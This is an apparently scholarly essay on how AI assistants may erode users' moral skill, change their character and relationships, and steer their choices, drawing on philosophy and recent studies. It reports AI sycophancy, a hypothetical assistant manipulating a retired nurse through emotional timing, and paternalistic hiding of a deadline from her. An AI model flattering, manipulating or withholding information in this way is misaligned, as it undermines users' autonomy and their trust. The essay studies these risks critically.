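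Moral skill may be harder to lose than skill at finding adenomas. Endoscopists look for adenomas only at work, whereas the manager still has to use moral judgement with her children and friends. But practice in one part of life may not carry over to another, since many people are patient with their children but cowardly with their staff.

Moral mistakes are also harder to learn from. A programmer usually finds out about a mistake when the code doesn't run, but an employee who receives an unfair message from a manager may say nothing and start looking for another job. If the manager's judgement got worse, her employees might notice before she did.

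The Australian National University's *TWCF Project Description*, a plan for research on "moral automation", treats the loss of moral skill as an open question and proposes to study it with philosophy, social psychology and computer science. A direct test of this loss could adapt the design of the patent-lawyer trial. According to its registration, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, participants drafted and criticised documents with and without AI, then did so again three months later, and raters judged the work without knowing who had used AI.

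For moral skill, researchers could randomly assign new managers to write difficult feedback alone, with an assistant that drafts it, or with an assistant that only asks questions. At the start and again after a year, every manager would handle some cases unaided, and the researchers would measure three things:

- *Noticing*: given an employee's file, does the manager spot without prompting that his work got worse just after his shifts changed?
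- *Judging*: does the manager give sensible reasons for what to say and what to leave out?
- *Responding*: how does the manager cope when an actor playing the employee disputes the criticism or starts to cry?

To show a lasting loss, the researchers would need to repeat the test after the managers had worked for some time without AI. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) argues that in existing trials, a poor result straight after the assistant is removed doesn't establish one.

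Scoring would be difficult, because sensible people disagree about how blunt to be. Raters would probably agree more easily on whether a manager had noticed the relevant facts and listened to the answer. Someone with a perfect score might still not be a good person, since a manager can use the same insight to manipulate people. Vallor treats moral skills as necessary for virtue but not sufficient.

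### Star navigation and GPS

Losing a skill doesn't always matter. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. This person has lost a skill without being disempowered, because they don't need that skill to see, judge or act well.

Some of the skills the manager has stopped practising are like star navigation. If she forgets how to structure a formal warning or write a tactful opening sentence, the assistant can do it for her and nobody is worse off. But she also used to work out whether an employee's reports were late because he was careless or because she had given him two jobs at once. She then had to decide whether he deserved another chance, tell him her decision and hear his reply.

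Losing those abilities could disempower her, because moral skill consists of noticing, judging and responding, which are nearly the same as seeing accurately, valuing and acting. The GPS argument is therefore a weak reply to Vallor, though it works well against worries about mental arithmetic.

Sharma and colleagues' view still differs from Vallor's, because they define disempowerment by what happens in a situation, not by a person's abilities. By their definition, the manager isn't disempowered if every message says what she would have said after careful thought, even if she could no longer have written any of them. Vallor would still say she has lost something.

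In practice, the two views may be fairly close. The manager needs her own view of the employee to tell whether a message matches what she would have said. If she stops forming such views, she can check the message only for tone and spelling.

### Is the assistant part of her mind?

A more radical reply is that she hasn't lost the skill at all. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address, just as someone else would recall it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook is part of Otto's mind because he always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. Similarly, one could say that the manager still has her skill at giving feedback, but part of it is now in the assistant.

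Her assistant meets those three conditions. Clark and Chalmers also mention a fourth, that Otto consciously accepted the information at some point, though they doubt it is strictly necessary. It seems important in the manager's case, because Otto finds his own beliefs in his notebook, while she gets a new judgement about an employee from her assistant, one she may never have considered. This is more like having a very good adviser. Clark and Chalmers were willing to say that another person could be part of someone's mind, but most people would find it odd to call a king wise because his minister is.

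But if the thesis is right, she can't blame the assistant for an unfair message, because the message came from her own mind. Losing the assistant would be more like having a brain injury than losing a tool, and an update from its developer could change her judgement overnight. She would therefore have less reason to worry about what she can do alone, but more reason to worry about what she has let into her mind.

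It also doesn't help when the employee comes to her office upset and she has to respond immediately. An assistant in her glasses could soon suggest what to say, but she would have to read its suggestions while he was talking, and he might reasonably want her full attention.

### When the assistant teaches

So far the comparison has been with a manager who gives feedback well by herself, but many managers don't. Another manager may have spent ten years putting off difficult conversations and then writing vague emails. By Aristotle's account, that is practice too, and it has made her worse. An assistant that gets her to tell people the truth promptly and kindly could be the best example she has had.

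People can learn from examples without much effort. In one experiment, people who only looked at a cover letter that an AI had revised improved their own writing as much as people who practised with the AI. If the manager reads her assistant's messages closely, she may learn how to separate a person's conduct from their character, or how to end with a specific request. She probably won't learn much if she only glances at the messages before approving them.

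She might learn more if the assistant left the thinking to her. It could ask what the employee did, what she thinks caused it and what she wants to happen next, then comment on her draft. This approach resembles the hints that protected the Turkish students' exam results, but it would take longer than approving a finished message.

The assistant would also have to be a good teacher. If it sides with its user, as chatbots often do in quarrels, it might teach her that her staff are always at fault. And people often don't choose to learn even when they could. The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* compares the Chinese results with gains from the bank's own controlled uses of AI, and warns that the losses from unsupervised use could far outweigh those gains.

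A manager's experience also matters. If managers are like the patent lawyers, someone who has given difficult feedback for years already has views to compare with the assistant's, and may get better by using it. A manager in her first job has little to compare it with. She could learn quickly from the assistant or never learn to give difficult feedback at all, so she has more reason to write the first draft herself.

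The manager may not be free to choose. In *Tools of war and virtue*, Hovd (2023) criticises Vallor for concentrating on individuals, and argues that technology is more likely to cause ethical deskilling by changing what institutions can do. An employer might see that feedback now takes the manager five minutes and give her twice as many staff. She would then have little time to think about any of them, however much she wanted to, and the new managers she trained would never see anyone do it.

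## Does having an obedient and powerful helper change a person's character and relationships?

Character includes what a person wants, expects and feels entitled to as well as her skills, so a manager could keep all her skill at handling people and still treat them worse. Philosophers worried about how being obeyed affects people long before machines could follow orders. Their usual examples were kings and slave owners, who could get most of what they wanted without persuading anyone.

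### The Ring of Gyges

In Book II of Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue about justice, Glaucon tells the story of Gyges, a shepherd who serves the king of Lydia. An earthquake opens the ground, and Gyges climbs down and takes a gold ring from a corpse. When he turns the ring's setting towards his palm, he becomes invisible. He gets himself sent to court as a messenger, seduces the queen, kills the king with her help and takes the throne.

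Glaucon then imagines giving one such ring to a just man and another to an unjust man. He argues that both would soon be stealing and killing as they pleased, and that people would privately think anyone who didn't was an idiot. On this view, justice is only a compromise. People would most like to wrong others and get away with it, and they most fear being wronged and unable to retaliate. They therefore agree to laws that rule out both, but someone with the ring no longer needs that agreement.

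Glaucon doesn't believe this, but he wants Socrates to refute it properly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, Socrates has to show that a just person everyone despises lives better than an unjust person everyone rewards for seeming just.

Socrates answers by dividing the soul into reason, spirit (which includes anger and the love of honour) and appetite. In Book IX of *The Republic*, he pictures them as a man, a lion and a many-headed beast joined inside a human skin. Wrongdoing feeds the beast and starves the man, so a wrongdoer whom nobody catches "only gets worse". Socrates considers the tyrant the most miserable person of all. The tyrant has flatterers but no friends, his desires outgrow his means of satisfying them, and power makes him more jealous and unjust. Near the end of the dialogue, Socrates returns to Gyges and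 concludes that people should act justly with or without the ring.

This describes some powerful people well, but it doesn't clearly refute Glaucon. Someone might use the ring once, to steal a comfortable income, and then live quietly with their appetites under control. Glaucon exaggerates too. In the die-roll experiments, about 95% of people who reported their own rolls were honest, though they could gain only pennies by lying.

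A personal assistant gives its user much less secrecy than the ring of Gyges, since it usually keeps a record of what the user asked for. *Deontic Scorekeeping, Commitment Laundering, and the Ring of Gyges*, a blog post that Milco admits is half-formed, casts the AI model rather than the user as Gyges, because people can't see most of what the model does. But Gyges also needed the queen's help to kill the king, and she could have refused. An assistant is more like the queen than the ring, though it is less likely to refuse.

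### Needing people who can refuse

A landlord who wants a tenant to leave before her lease ends might decide to make her life unpleasant by sending stern letters that stay just inside the law, booking inspections at awkward hours, and searching her social media for anything he could use. With an AI assistant, he can arrange all of this by himself in an evening. Otherwise he would have to ask his letting agent, a solicitor, and perhaps a nephew who is good with computers, and any of them could refuse, ask what she had done wrong, or warn her.

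Other people restrain him even before they refuse. To get their help, he has to say what he wants, and it may sound worse aloud than it did in his head. He may never ask the nephew, because he can imagine the look on his face. Someone who has to justify himself to other people for years may also learn to do it when he is alone, which is part of having a conscience.

Milco makes a related point, drawing on the philosopher Robert Brandom's idea that people in conversation keep track of what others have said and done, and object to inconsistencies. Milco argues that language models can't properly take part in this, partly because they forget. Assistants that keep notes on their users forget less. One could remind the landlord that last month he promised the tenant a new boiler. But he doesn't have to face it at a family dinner, and he has little reason to care what it thinks of him.

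Gabriel and colleagues apply a similar argument to companionship. They quote a user of Replika, an AI companion app, who preferred it to people because "I'm in control, and I can do what I want." They worry that such users will face only as much friction as they find comfortable, and never real resistance from another person. They note that virtue ethicists think dealing with imperfect people helps us develop self-control, courage and empathy.

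Other people don't always stop us from doing harm. In Stanley Milgram's experiments in the 1960s, many ordinary people obeyed a researcher's instructions to give what they thought were dangerous electric shocks. Some letting agents would harass a tenant for a fee. Other people's refusal to help can also stop someone from doing good things. A woman who wants to leave a controlling husband may have to find a flat and a lawyer while everyone around her takes his side. An assistant that doesn't need persuading is a great advantage to her.

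Still, about half of the human agents in the die-roll experiments refused to cheat fully for someone else, so human helpers do provide some restraint. That restraint probably matters most for petty cruelty like the landlord's, which is legal enough to get past an assistant's guardrails but which he would be ashamed to ask his nephew to carry out.

### Hegel's master

G. W. F. Hegel argued that a master, unlike the landlord, doesn't get what he wants. In a passage of the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), two people each want the other to recognise them as free and independent, and they fight over it. If one kills the other, the winner has nobody left to recognise him. If one surrenders, he becomes the other's servant, and the winner seems to have everything, because the servant both works for him and acknowledges him.

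*What's Wrong with the Master?* (2025), a philosophy paper, explains the two usual reasons for thinking that the arrangement between master and servant fails. The master wanted independence, but he now relies on the servant for everything he consumes. He also wanted recognition from an equal, but he gets it only from someone he looks down on. The servant learns by working on the world, while the master no longer does that work.

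The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied Hegel's idea of the master to automation in *The tragedy of the master* (2015). He argued that the main problem was that people would remain masters of machines, whereas others had warned that machines would enslave people. These "vulnerable, alienated, and automated masters" would depend on machines and lose direct contact with the world the machines worked on. In his view, supervising a machine wouldn't restore that contact, but repairing one would, because repair takes practical knowledge. A surgeon who operates through a robot also performs much of the action directly. By this standard, someone who spends the day approving an assistant's requests is a master in Hegel's sense, while someone who writes a letter with its help is at most partly one.

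Coeckelbergh went on to criticise his own argument, including the habit of describing technology in terms of masters and slaves. Hegel's critics give further reasons for caution. Frantz Fanon, who wrote about colonialism, observed that real masters laughed at the slave's opinion of them and wanted only the work. Allen Wood pointed out that masters can get recognition from one another. Both objections seem even stronger when the servant is a machine, because someone who tells an assistant to chase a refund wants the refund and can get recognition from friends.

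Hegel's argument applies better when people do want an assistant's approval. A man who shows an assistant his novel and is told it is brilliant learns very little if the assistant would have praised almost anything. Like Hegel's master, he wants a free judgement from something he expects to please him.

*What's Wrong with the Master?* concludes that Hegel's argument misses the main point, which is that domination wrongs the servant, whether or not it disappoints the master. That seems right when the servant is a person. But if an assistant has no interests, it can't be wronged, so the case against commanding it has to rest on how doing so affects the user and other people.

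### From Kant's dog to the chatbot

Immanuel Kant made an argument of this kind about animals. He thought that people have direct duties only to rational beings, so a man who has his old dog shot because it can no longer work does not wrong the dog. But Kant also thought that the man damages his own capacity for kindness, and that people who are cruel to animals become harder towards other people. The robot ethicist Kate Darling extended the argument to social robots, suggesting that if people respond to a robot as though it were alive, hurting it might harden them in a similar way.

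The argument about cruelty to animals extends best to machines that seem to suffer. A person who beats a dog has to ignore its distress, and that may make it easier to ignore a child's. Ignoring a companion robot's pleading may have a similar effect, even if the robot feels nothing. But an assistant that replies "Done" shows no distress for its user to ignore. Leaving out "please" isn't cruel, and it gives no more reason to worry about a user's character than pressing a lift button does.

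However, many people share Kant's intuition. In *The experience of humans' and robots' mutual (im)politeness in enacted service scenarios* (2024), 20 of 24 participants disapproved of people being rude to a robot, even a rude one. Their main reason was that the rudeness might affect bystanders or become a habit for the rude person.

In *How Human is AI?*, Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026) tested whether the tone people use with a chatbot affects how they write to a person. They asked Americans with supervisory jobs to work on two tasks with ChatGPT. Some had to praise it and tell it to feel proud, others had to blame it and tell it to feel ashamed, a third group had to express anger, and the rest stayed neutral. Everyone then wrote an email, without AI, to an imaginary subordinate who had forgotten to test a product properly.

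People who had blamed ChatGPT wrote more hostile emails to Jamie than people who had praised it. The gap in rated hostility was roughly 0.8 standard deviations, which psychologists usually consider large. But Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between either group and the neutral one, so blaming may have made people harsher or praising may have made them kinder. The experiment was also short, and the researchers had told participants which tone to use. It shows that a tone can carry over from one message to the next, but not that years of snapping at an assistant would turn someone into a harsh boss.

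Studies of voice assistants suggest that people can keep how they treat an assistant separate from how they treat other people. In 2021, Alexis Hiniker and colleagues taught children to say "bungo" to make a slow-talking character on a screen speed up. Many of the children then tried the word on a parent who spoke slowly, but few used it with a researcher. In 2019, Nathan Burton and James Gaskin reported finding no link between rudeness to digital assistants and rudeness to other people, though they had expected one. A survey like theirs could easily miss a gradual change.

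Impatience may be a more realistic worry than cruelty, because a good assistant gives its user little to be angry about. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) suggests that people who see human qualities in machines may come to see other people as machine-like. A person used to getting complete answers within seconds might start to treat a slow colleague as a faulty device, though this is still conjecture.

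### When the assistant rings a friend

In the DeepMind report by Gabriel and colleagues, the chapter on relationships (Arianna Manzini et al.) sets a minimum standard for relationships between users and assistants, based on four values. It leaves users free to decide what they want beyond that.

*Benefit* means that a relationship is good for the people in it, either by being useful or by making life more meaningful. A relationship whose burdens consistently outweigh its benefits is suspect. *Flourishing* means that a relationship leaves people room to become who they want to be. *Autonomy* requires, among other things, that people understand what they consent to and aren't pressured into it. *Care* is a commitment to meet another person's needs, which requires attention to that person's particular situation.

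The chapter applies these values mainly to users, but they are just as helpful for thinking about users' friends. Suppose a woman's friend is waiting for biopsy results. She is busy, so her assistant calls him. It says it is calling on her behalf, asks how he is, has dinner delivered to him and sends her a two-line summary.

The friend benefited, because he got a dinner he wouldn't otherwise have had. His autonomy is intact too, because the assistant told him it was an AI and he could have hung up. But most of the care is missing. He told the assistant he was fine, and she didn't hear how long he took to say it. If she had rung him herself, she might have cancelled her evening and gone to see him. She also missed a chance to get better at talking to someone who is frightened, which matters for her own flourishing.

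The call would also have shown him that she was willing to give up twenty minutes for him. An assistant can make a hundred such calls with almost no time or effort from its user, so he would learn little from one about what he means to her. If the assistant pretended to be her, he would be falsely reassured, and if he found out, he might wonder about every kind message she had ever sent.

How an assistant affects a friendship depends largely on what the user delegates. Suppose her friend is having a biopsy. An assistant that notices the date, moves a meeting and reminds her to ring him at six has made her a better friend. So has one that books a restaurant when he gets good news. But if she delegates the conversation itself, it loses most of its point.

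The friend may also let his assistant write his messages. The two assistants could then exchange birthday wishes and sympathetic messages for years, making the friendship look unusually attentive even though the two people rarely thought of each other.

Friends also need favours from each other, such as a lift to the airport, help with a form, or advice about a difficult child. Favours give them a reason to meet and a way to show that they trust each other, but asking is often awkward, so people might rather ask an assistant. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that an AI system can help someone without being motivated to care about them for their own sake, and asks whether people can benefit an AI friend at all. If they can't, someone who turns to an assistant for everything has fewer occasions to help someone in return.

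### Do people with AI companions see less of other people?

People can become strongly attached to AI systems. Gabriel and colleagues report that when the company behind Replika withdrew some of its AI companions' features, users said they felt as though they had lost their best friend. It is harder to establish whether such attachments replace human ones.

In the longest recent study, *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for chatting with invented characters, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. People who had chatted more intensively at the start tended to use chatbots more for company a year later, and to tell the chatbots more about themselves. At the second survey, heavier users spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

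The effects were small. Zhang and colleagues report how many standard deviations one measure changes when another rises by one standard deviation. For intensity of use and time with people, the figure was −0.17. For time with people and well-being, it was about 0.14. Multiplying them gives the link between use and well-being that runs through time with people:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

A person whose use was one standard deviation above average would have well-being about a fiftieth of a standard deviation lower because they spent less time with people, a difference nobody would notice in one person. Zhang and colleagues' figures don't clearly support their claim that less time with people mainly explains why heavier users had lower well-being. The part of the link that time with people didn't explain was larger, at −0.06, though so uncertain that it could have been zero.

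The direction of causation is also unclear. The researchers measured time with people only in the second survey, along with that year's chatbot use, so perhaps people who were already seeing less of their friends turned to chatbots for company. Almost two-thirds of the original participants didn't complete the second survey.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports a randomised trial, which can separate cause from effect. The 183 participants either chatted with an AI companion every day for 21 days or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on their loneliness, social health or relationships with other people. Four weeks after the trial, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. Within the companion group, people who saw the chatbot as more human reported that it had affected their dealings with others more, but their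 answers could reflect how they thought about the chatbot as much as how they behaved.

These results are compatible. Three weeks may be too short for a friendship to fade, and people assigned a companion by researchers may use it differently from people who went looking for one. Users describe both good and bad effects. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), a study of intimacy with AI, has separate categories for people who became less patient with human imperfections, people who neglected someone in their care, and people whose AI relationships supplemented their human ones.

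All this research concerns AI companions, which are designed for conversation. An assistant that runs errands might take less of its user's social time, or free some up. But the way people use chatbots can change. In Zhang and colleagues' study, 331 people were still using chatbots at the second survey. The number of them who described using chatbots for companionship had risen from 173 to 217.

### Servants, secretaries and vacuum cleaners

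Being served does not always ruin a person's character. Rich people have had servants for thousands of years, and executives have had secretaries for more than a century, and not all of them became tyrants. But this history is less reassuring than it first seems, because a user never has to win over an AI assistant. Servants and secretaries could gossip, sulk or resign, so an employer who wanted to keep them had to take some account of their feelings. Even slaves had some power over their owners. In Book IX of *The Republic*, Socrates imagines a god carrying off a man and his fifty slaves to a wilderness where no other free men can help him. The man would soon be flattering his slaves and promising them their freedom.

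Comparing assistants to tools is more reassuring, since using a dishwasher doesn't make people arrogant. Freire and colleagues suggest thinking of AI systems as "agentic tools", which can pursue goals with some independence while people set the goals and limits. A user who thinks of an assistant as a tool doesn't see it as a servant to feel superior to or a substitute for friends. Many people seem to take this view. Even on Character.AI, about 40% of the users who stayed described their chatbot as a tool, an assistant or a system.

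However, it may be hard to keep thinking this way about something that talks. Freire and colleagues argue that knowing a system is a machine may not stop people from responding as though it had a mind. People do this even with machines that don't talk. Some owners of Roomba robot vacuum cleaners, Gabriel and colleagues note, have cleaned the floor themselves so that the robot could rest. (This is rather endearing, and hardly suggests that owning an obedient machine makes people callous.)

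The strongest reason to think that assistants could be good for relationships is probably that they save time. Someone who no longer spends Saturday morning on paperwork can spend it with a friend, though they could also spend it on more work or on their phone. Users can ask their assistant to help them make time for friends. An assistant with access to two months of messages could then mention that its user hasn't seen a particular friend since October and that both are free on Thursday.

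An assistant might also set a good example. It can stay courteous with a rude customer-service agent when its user would have lost their temper, and the user may pick up some of its phrases. Gabriel and colleagues cite research in which suggested email replies led people to write more positively and made them seem more cooperative to recipients. The experiment with Jamie's emails also fits this hopeful view, since practising praise may have made the difference. But an assistant's patience takes no effort, and a user who treats it as the standard may find tired spouses and busy colleagues disappointing.

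### If assistants had interests of their own

These arguments all assume that nothing a user does can be good or bad for the assistant. Freire and colleagues point out that the ability to plan and act doesn't imply the ability to feel, so an assistant's competence isn't evidence that it has a welfare. But if some assistants did have interests, cruelty to them would be wrong because it harmed them, and Kant's argument about the user's character would be secondary. The objection to domination in *What's Wrong with the Master?* might also apply to them.

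Users could then also owe their assistants something in return for their help, and it would be harder to justify building assistants that almost never refuse. An assistant free to turn down work it found objectionable would be less convenient, but the landlord would again have to persuade someone to help him.

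## Whose purposes does the assistant serve?

An assistant can work against its user even if it has no interests of its own, because it may serve those of the company that built it or the shops and banks it deals with. Even an assistant built only for its user's benefit could serve her badly if it decided for itself what was good for her.

### Persuasion, manipulation and paternalism

Suppose a retired nurse is thinking of putting most of her savings into a friend's café. Her assistant, which can read her bank statements, messages and sleep tracker data, tries to stop her.

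It could use *rational persuasion*, which means giving her reasons. It might point out that the café lost money in two of the last three years, and that she would have only four months' living costs left. She can check both claims, and even if she accepts them, she can still decide to help her friend.

*Manipulation* bypasses her judgement instead. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), an Oxford researcher who studies AI's effects on society, contrasts persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, with manipulation, which deceives them. But an assistant that knows its user well may not need to deceive her. It could wait until eleven at night, when she is tired from sleeping badly the night before, and then mention how much her late husband hated debt. That could be true, and even a good reason to hesitate, but the assistant has picked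 the moment when she is least able to weigh it. One rough test is whether the tactic would still influence her if she knew how it worked. She would still care about the café's losses if she knew why the assistant had mentioned them, but she would probably resent the timing of the remark about her husband.

*Paternalism* means interfering with someone's choices for their own good. Suppose the friend emails to say that she needs an answer by Friday, and the assistant puts this at the bottom of a long morning summary, where the nurse misses it. The assistant has then made the decision about the café for the nurse without changing her mind.

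Whether an assistant influences someone honestly is a separate question from who benefits. A company that sells a rival investment could profit from an honest argument against the café, and manipulation could save the nurse from a terrible mistake. Paternalism is sometimes reasonable. If a large transfer looks like a scam, most people would be glad if their assistant held it for an hour and told them why. The hidden deadline is worse than that delay because the nurse can't object to something she doesn't know about.

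### How persuasive is AI?

Researchers have studied persuasion far more than the other two. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

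The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They helped choose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win a £1,000 prize. They moved people's ratings 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral subject did, and the AI moved them another 4.6 points. In a later experiment, the AI beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. Letting the debaters practise against the AI didn't significantly improve their results.

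The AI lost its advantage only when the researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as a person. Without that limit, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with the debaters' 54. The limit reduced its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across the experiments, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People's sense that the other side had made things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it said was wrong.

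The AI gave people reasons, but nobody can check 37 claims in 14 minutes. If an assistant gives the nurse a long, fluent case against the café, it may bypass her judgement almost as effectively as the late-night message would.

The AI also changed what people did with their money. In the last experiment, people could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

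Most of these effects faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up with people from the first three experiments five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations after about four and a half months.

Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that 14 minutes of sustained attention is hard to get outside a paid survey. A political campaign would have to win that attention, but an assistant already has it and can return to the subject later. The persuaders in these experiments didn't know the people they talked to. An assistant with years of someone's messages might be more persuasive, although the AI beat the debaters without such knowledge.

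### Eight weeks of hidden argument

All of this was open argument, which people can at least recognise and resist. Many people are more worried about steering they don't notice.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that quietly argued against each user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

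Eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force anyone into such a conversation. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues more broadly that the persuasive power AI shows in studies has not appeared in the real world.

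This is good evidence against the most dramatic fear, that months of slanted remarks could change someone's political convictions without their noticing. It is weaker evidence about a personal assistant. The chatbot could slant its remarks only when the subject came up, whereas an assistant that works overnight can raise a subject with its user every morning. Also, many people already have opinions about economic policy, but few have a settled view on which of four home insurers is best. An assistant can even steer that choice without changing any opinion, by showing the user only two of the four.

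How much an AI changes people's opinions is also a poor guide to how much it changes their actions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with an AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most didn't get the most signatures, and there was no significant correlation between the two effects. A chatbot that barely changes someone's opinions could still affect what they do.

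An assistant may influence users more by helping them write than by what it says in conversation. UNN's *AI can influence public opinion even if its bias is known* describes a study in *Science Advances* in which 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking. They had help from an AI that the researchers had set to favour one side. The writers' views moved towards that side, and moved further than when similar suggestions were shown as static text. Warning the writers about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference.

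The two findings can both be right. The writers had to think about the issue while the AI supplied the words, whereas the policy may have come up only occasionally in the eight-week experiment. If that explains the difference, an assistant's stray comments are less of a danger to users' opinions than the work they hand over to it. For example, a man who has his assistant draft a letter to his local paper about a new housing estate may come to believe what the letter says.

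### What the makers gain

Companies could have several reasons to steer their users, and these depend on how each company makes money.

A flat subscription is probably the least harmful way to fund an assistant. The company earns the same amount however much the customer uses the assistant, and heavy use raises its computing bill. But it loses money when customers leave, so it gains if they can't easily manage without the assistant or take its saved notes to a competitor.

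Advertising gives a company more reason to influence what people buy. Meta earns nearly all its revenue from advertising and offers Muse free for most everyday uses. OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT in early 2026 and promised that the adverts would not affect its answers.

Companies can also take a share of what users spend. When OpenAI let Americans buy products inside ChatGPT in September 2025, it charged the shops a fee on each completed sale and said the fee did not influence which products ChatGPT showed. But even if the ranking is perfectly fair, the company still has a conflict of interest. Someone who asks for help choosing a winter coat may already own two good ones, and the company earns no fee if the assistant points this out and they decide not to buy another.

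These are conflicts of interest in the ordinary sense, like a judge owning shares in a company whose case they are hearing. They give people a reason to check the advice, but they don't prove that it is bad.

Training an assistant on users' approval tends to reward flattery, even if its developer doesn't intend this. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it had made the model excessively flattering. The company later admitted that it had relied too heavily on short-term feedback such as thumbs up and thumbs down.

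That also makes the other incentives harder to guard against. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, which predates its latest rules, OpenAI committed its models to serving the user's benefit rather than revenue. But a model can follow that rule while the company tests two versions and keeps the one whose users spend more. Outsiders could look for this by sending identically worded shopping requests from many accounts, some for products that earn the company a fee and some for products that don't, and comparing how often the assistant recommends buying nothing.

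### What the published rules say

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how they want their models to behave. OpenAI rewrote its document, the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduces these values as faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

The new Spec limits how paternalistic the model can be. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model may suggest that he could regret it, but it must not treat its prediction of what he would decide on reflection "as a decision the user has already made" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). Mowshowitz says the AI should warn people that they are being idiots and then let them go ahead. The Spec's rule would forbid the assistant from hiding the friend's deadline from the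 nurse.

Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes further examples from the Spec. Before booking a user's business trip to London, the model should propose exact limits: a budget of $4,000 and 24 hours to finish. It may not exceed either limit, even if doing so would be in the user's interest. In another example, a user tells the model to get a $150 ticket-change fee cancelled by any means. The airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers, but the model may not invent a death in the family.

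In a harder example, a user has asked the model to stop him from ordering sweets on impulse. If he later asks for a chocolate cake, the model should check once, and order it if he confirms. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to set stricter limits on themselves, so that overriding them takes real effort. Both positions respect the man's autonomy in some way, but they differ on whether he governs himself better by keeping to his earlier plan or by deciding in the moment. Strict enforcement would hardly be paternalism in the usual sense, because he made the rule himself.

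The Spec also covers a subtle form of flattery, which is tailoring answers to a user's politics. A user who has mentioned being a committed Democrat should still get both sides of a Supreme Court decision. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can request a particular slant, but the model shouldn't choose one based on what they seem to want to hear.

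Anthropic's equivalent is Claude's constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts its emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's principles and rules of action. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude not to flatter people or try to increase their engagement or reliance. It accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection, as when someone asks for a piece of code but may not want to learn programming. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it but also care whether they have other people to turn to. Anthropic also suggests a test for manipulation much like the one above. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong.

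The two documents would lead to the same behaviour in most cases, but they have different weaknesses. Anthropic's test for reliance requires the model to predict what a person would endorse on reflection, and a model that relied too heavily on its prediction could become paternalistic. OpenAI guards against paternalism by leaving each decision with the user. But people can become dependent through hundreds of small decisions that each seem sensible, and a model that considers them one at a time may never warn the user. OpenAI's new principle of strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves could help if models apply it across months of use.

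Published rules also describe how companies want their assistants to behave, and the assistants may not follow them. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Spec. Anthropic's own grading showed sycophancy in a quarter of Claude's relationship conversations in spring 2026, a few months after the company published the rule against flattery. Anthropic deserves some credit for releasing that figure, but users shouldn't have to depend on companies to evaluate their own assistants.

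### Should an assistant ask more questions or fewer?

The metrics companies choose may influence their assistants as much as any written rule. Wu and colleagues' Agentic Oversight Index, U − λP, takes the value the assistant delivers (U) and subtracts a weighted penalty (λP) for the user's effort in steering and checking the assistant.

Wu and colleagues see progress as a series of levels. At the lowest, the user makes the decisions and does much of the work. At the highest, the assistant runs a whole area of the user's life, such as travel, and the user mainly audits the results, settles disputes and changes the policy. A person could use different levels for different areas.

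Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Combodied Agents*, object to measuring progress by how much work disappears from the human side. They would judge an assistant by what its user can understand, decide and do over time, and they explicitly reject engagement, dependence and maximum automation as measures of success. (The name combines "companion" and "body".)

Ding and colleagues give the example of an older person who misses a dose of medicine. He may have forgotten it, become confused, had side effects, or decided to stop taking it. Another reminder helps only if he forgot. If he has decided to stop, repeated reminders will pester him, and he may need to talk to his doctor instead. The assistant can't tell which response is right unless it asks. In their view, the best action is sometimes to ask a question, request confirmation, or stay silent.

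The index can allow for this example. A question is worth asking if it adds more value than the effort it costs:

increase in U > λ × increase in P

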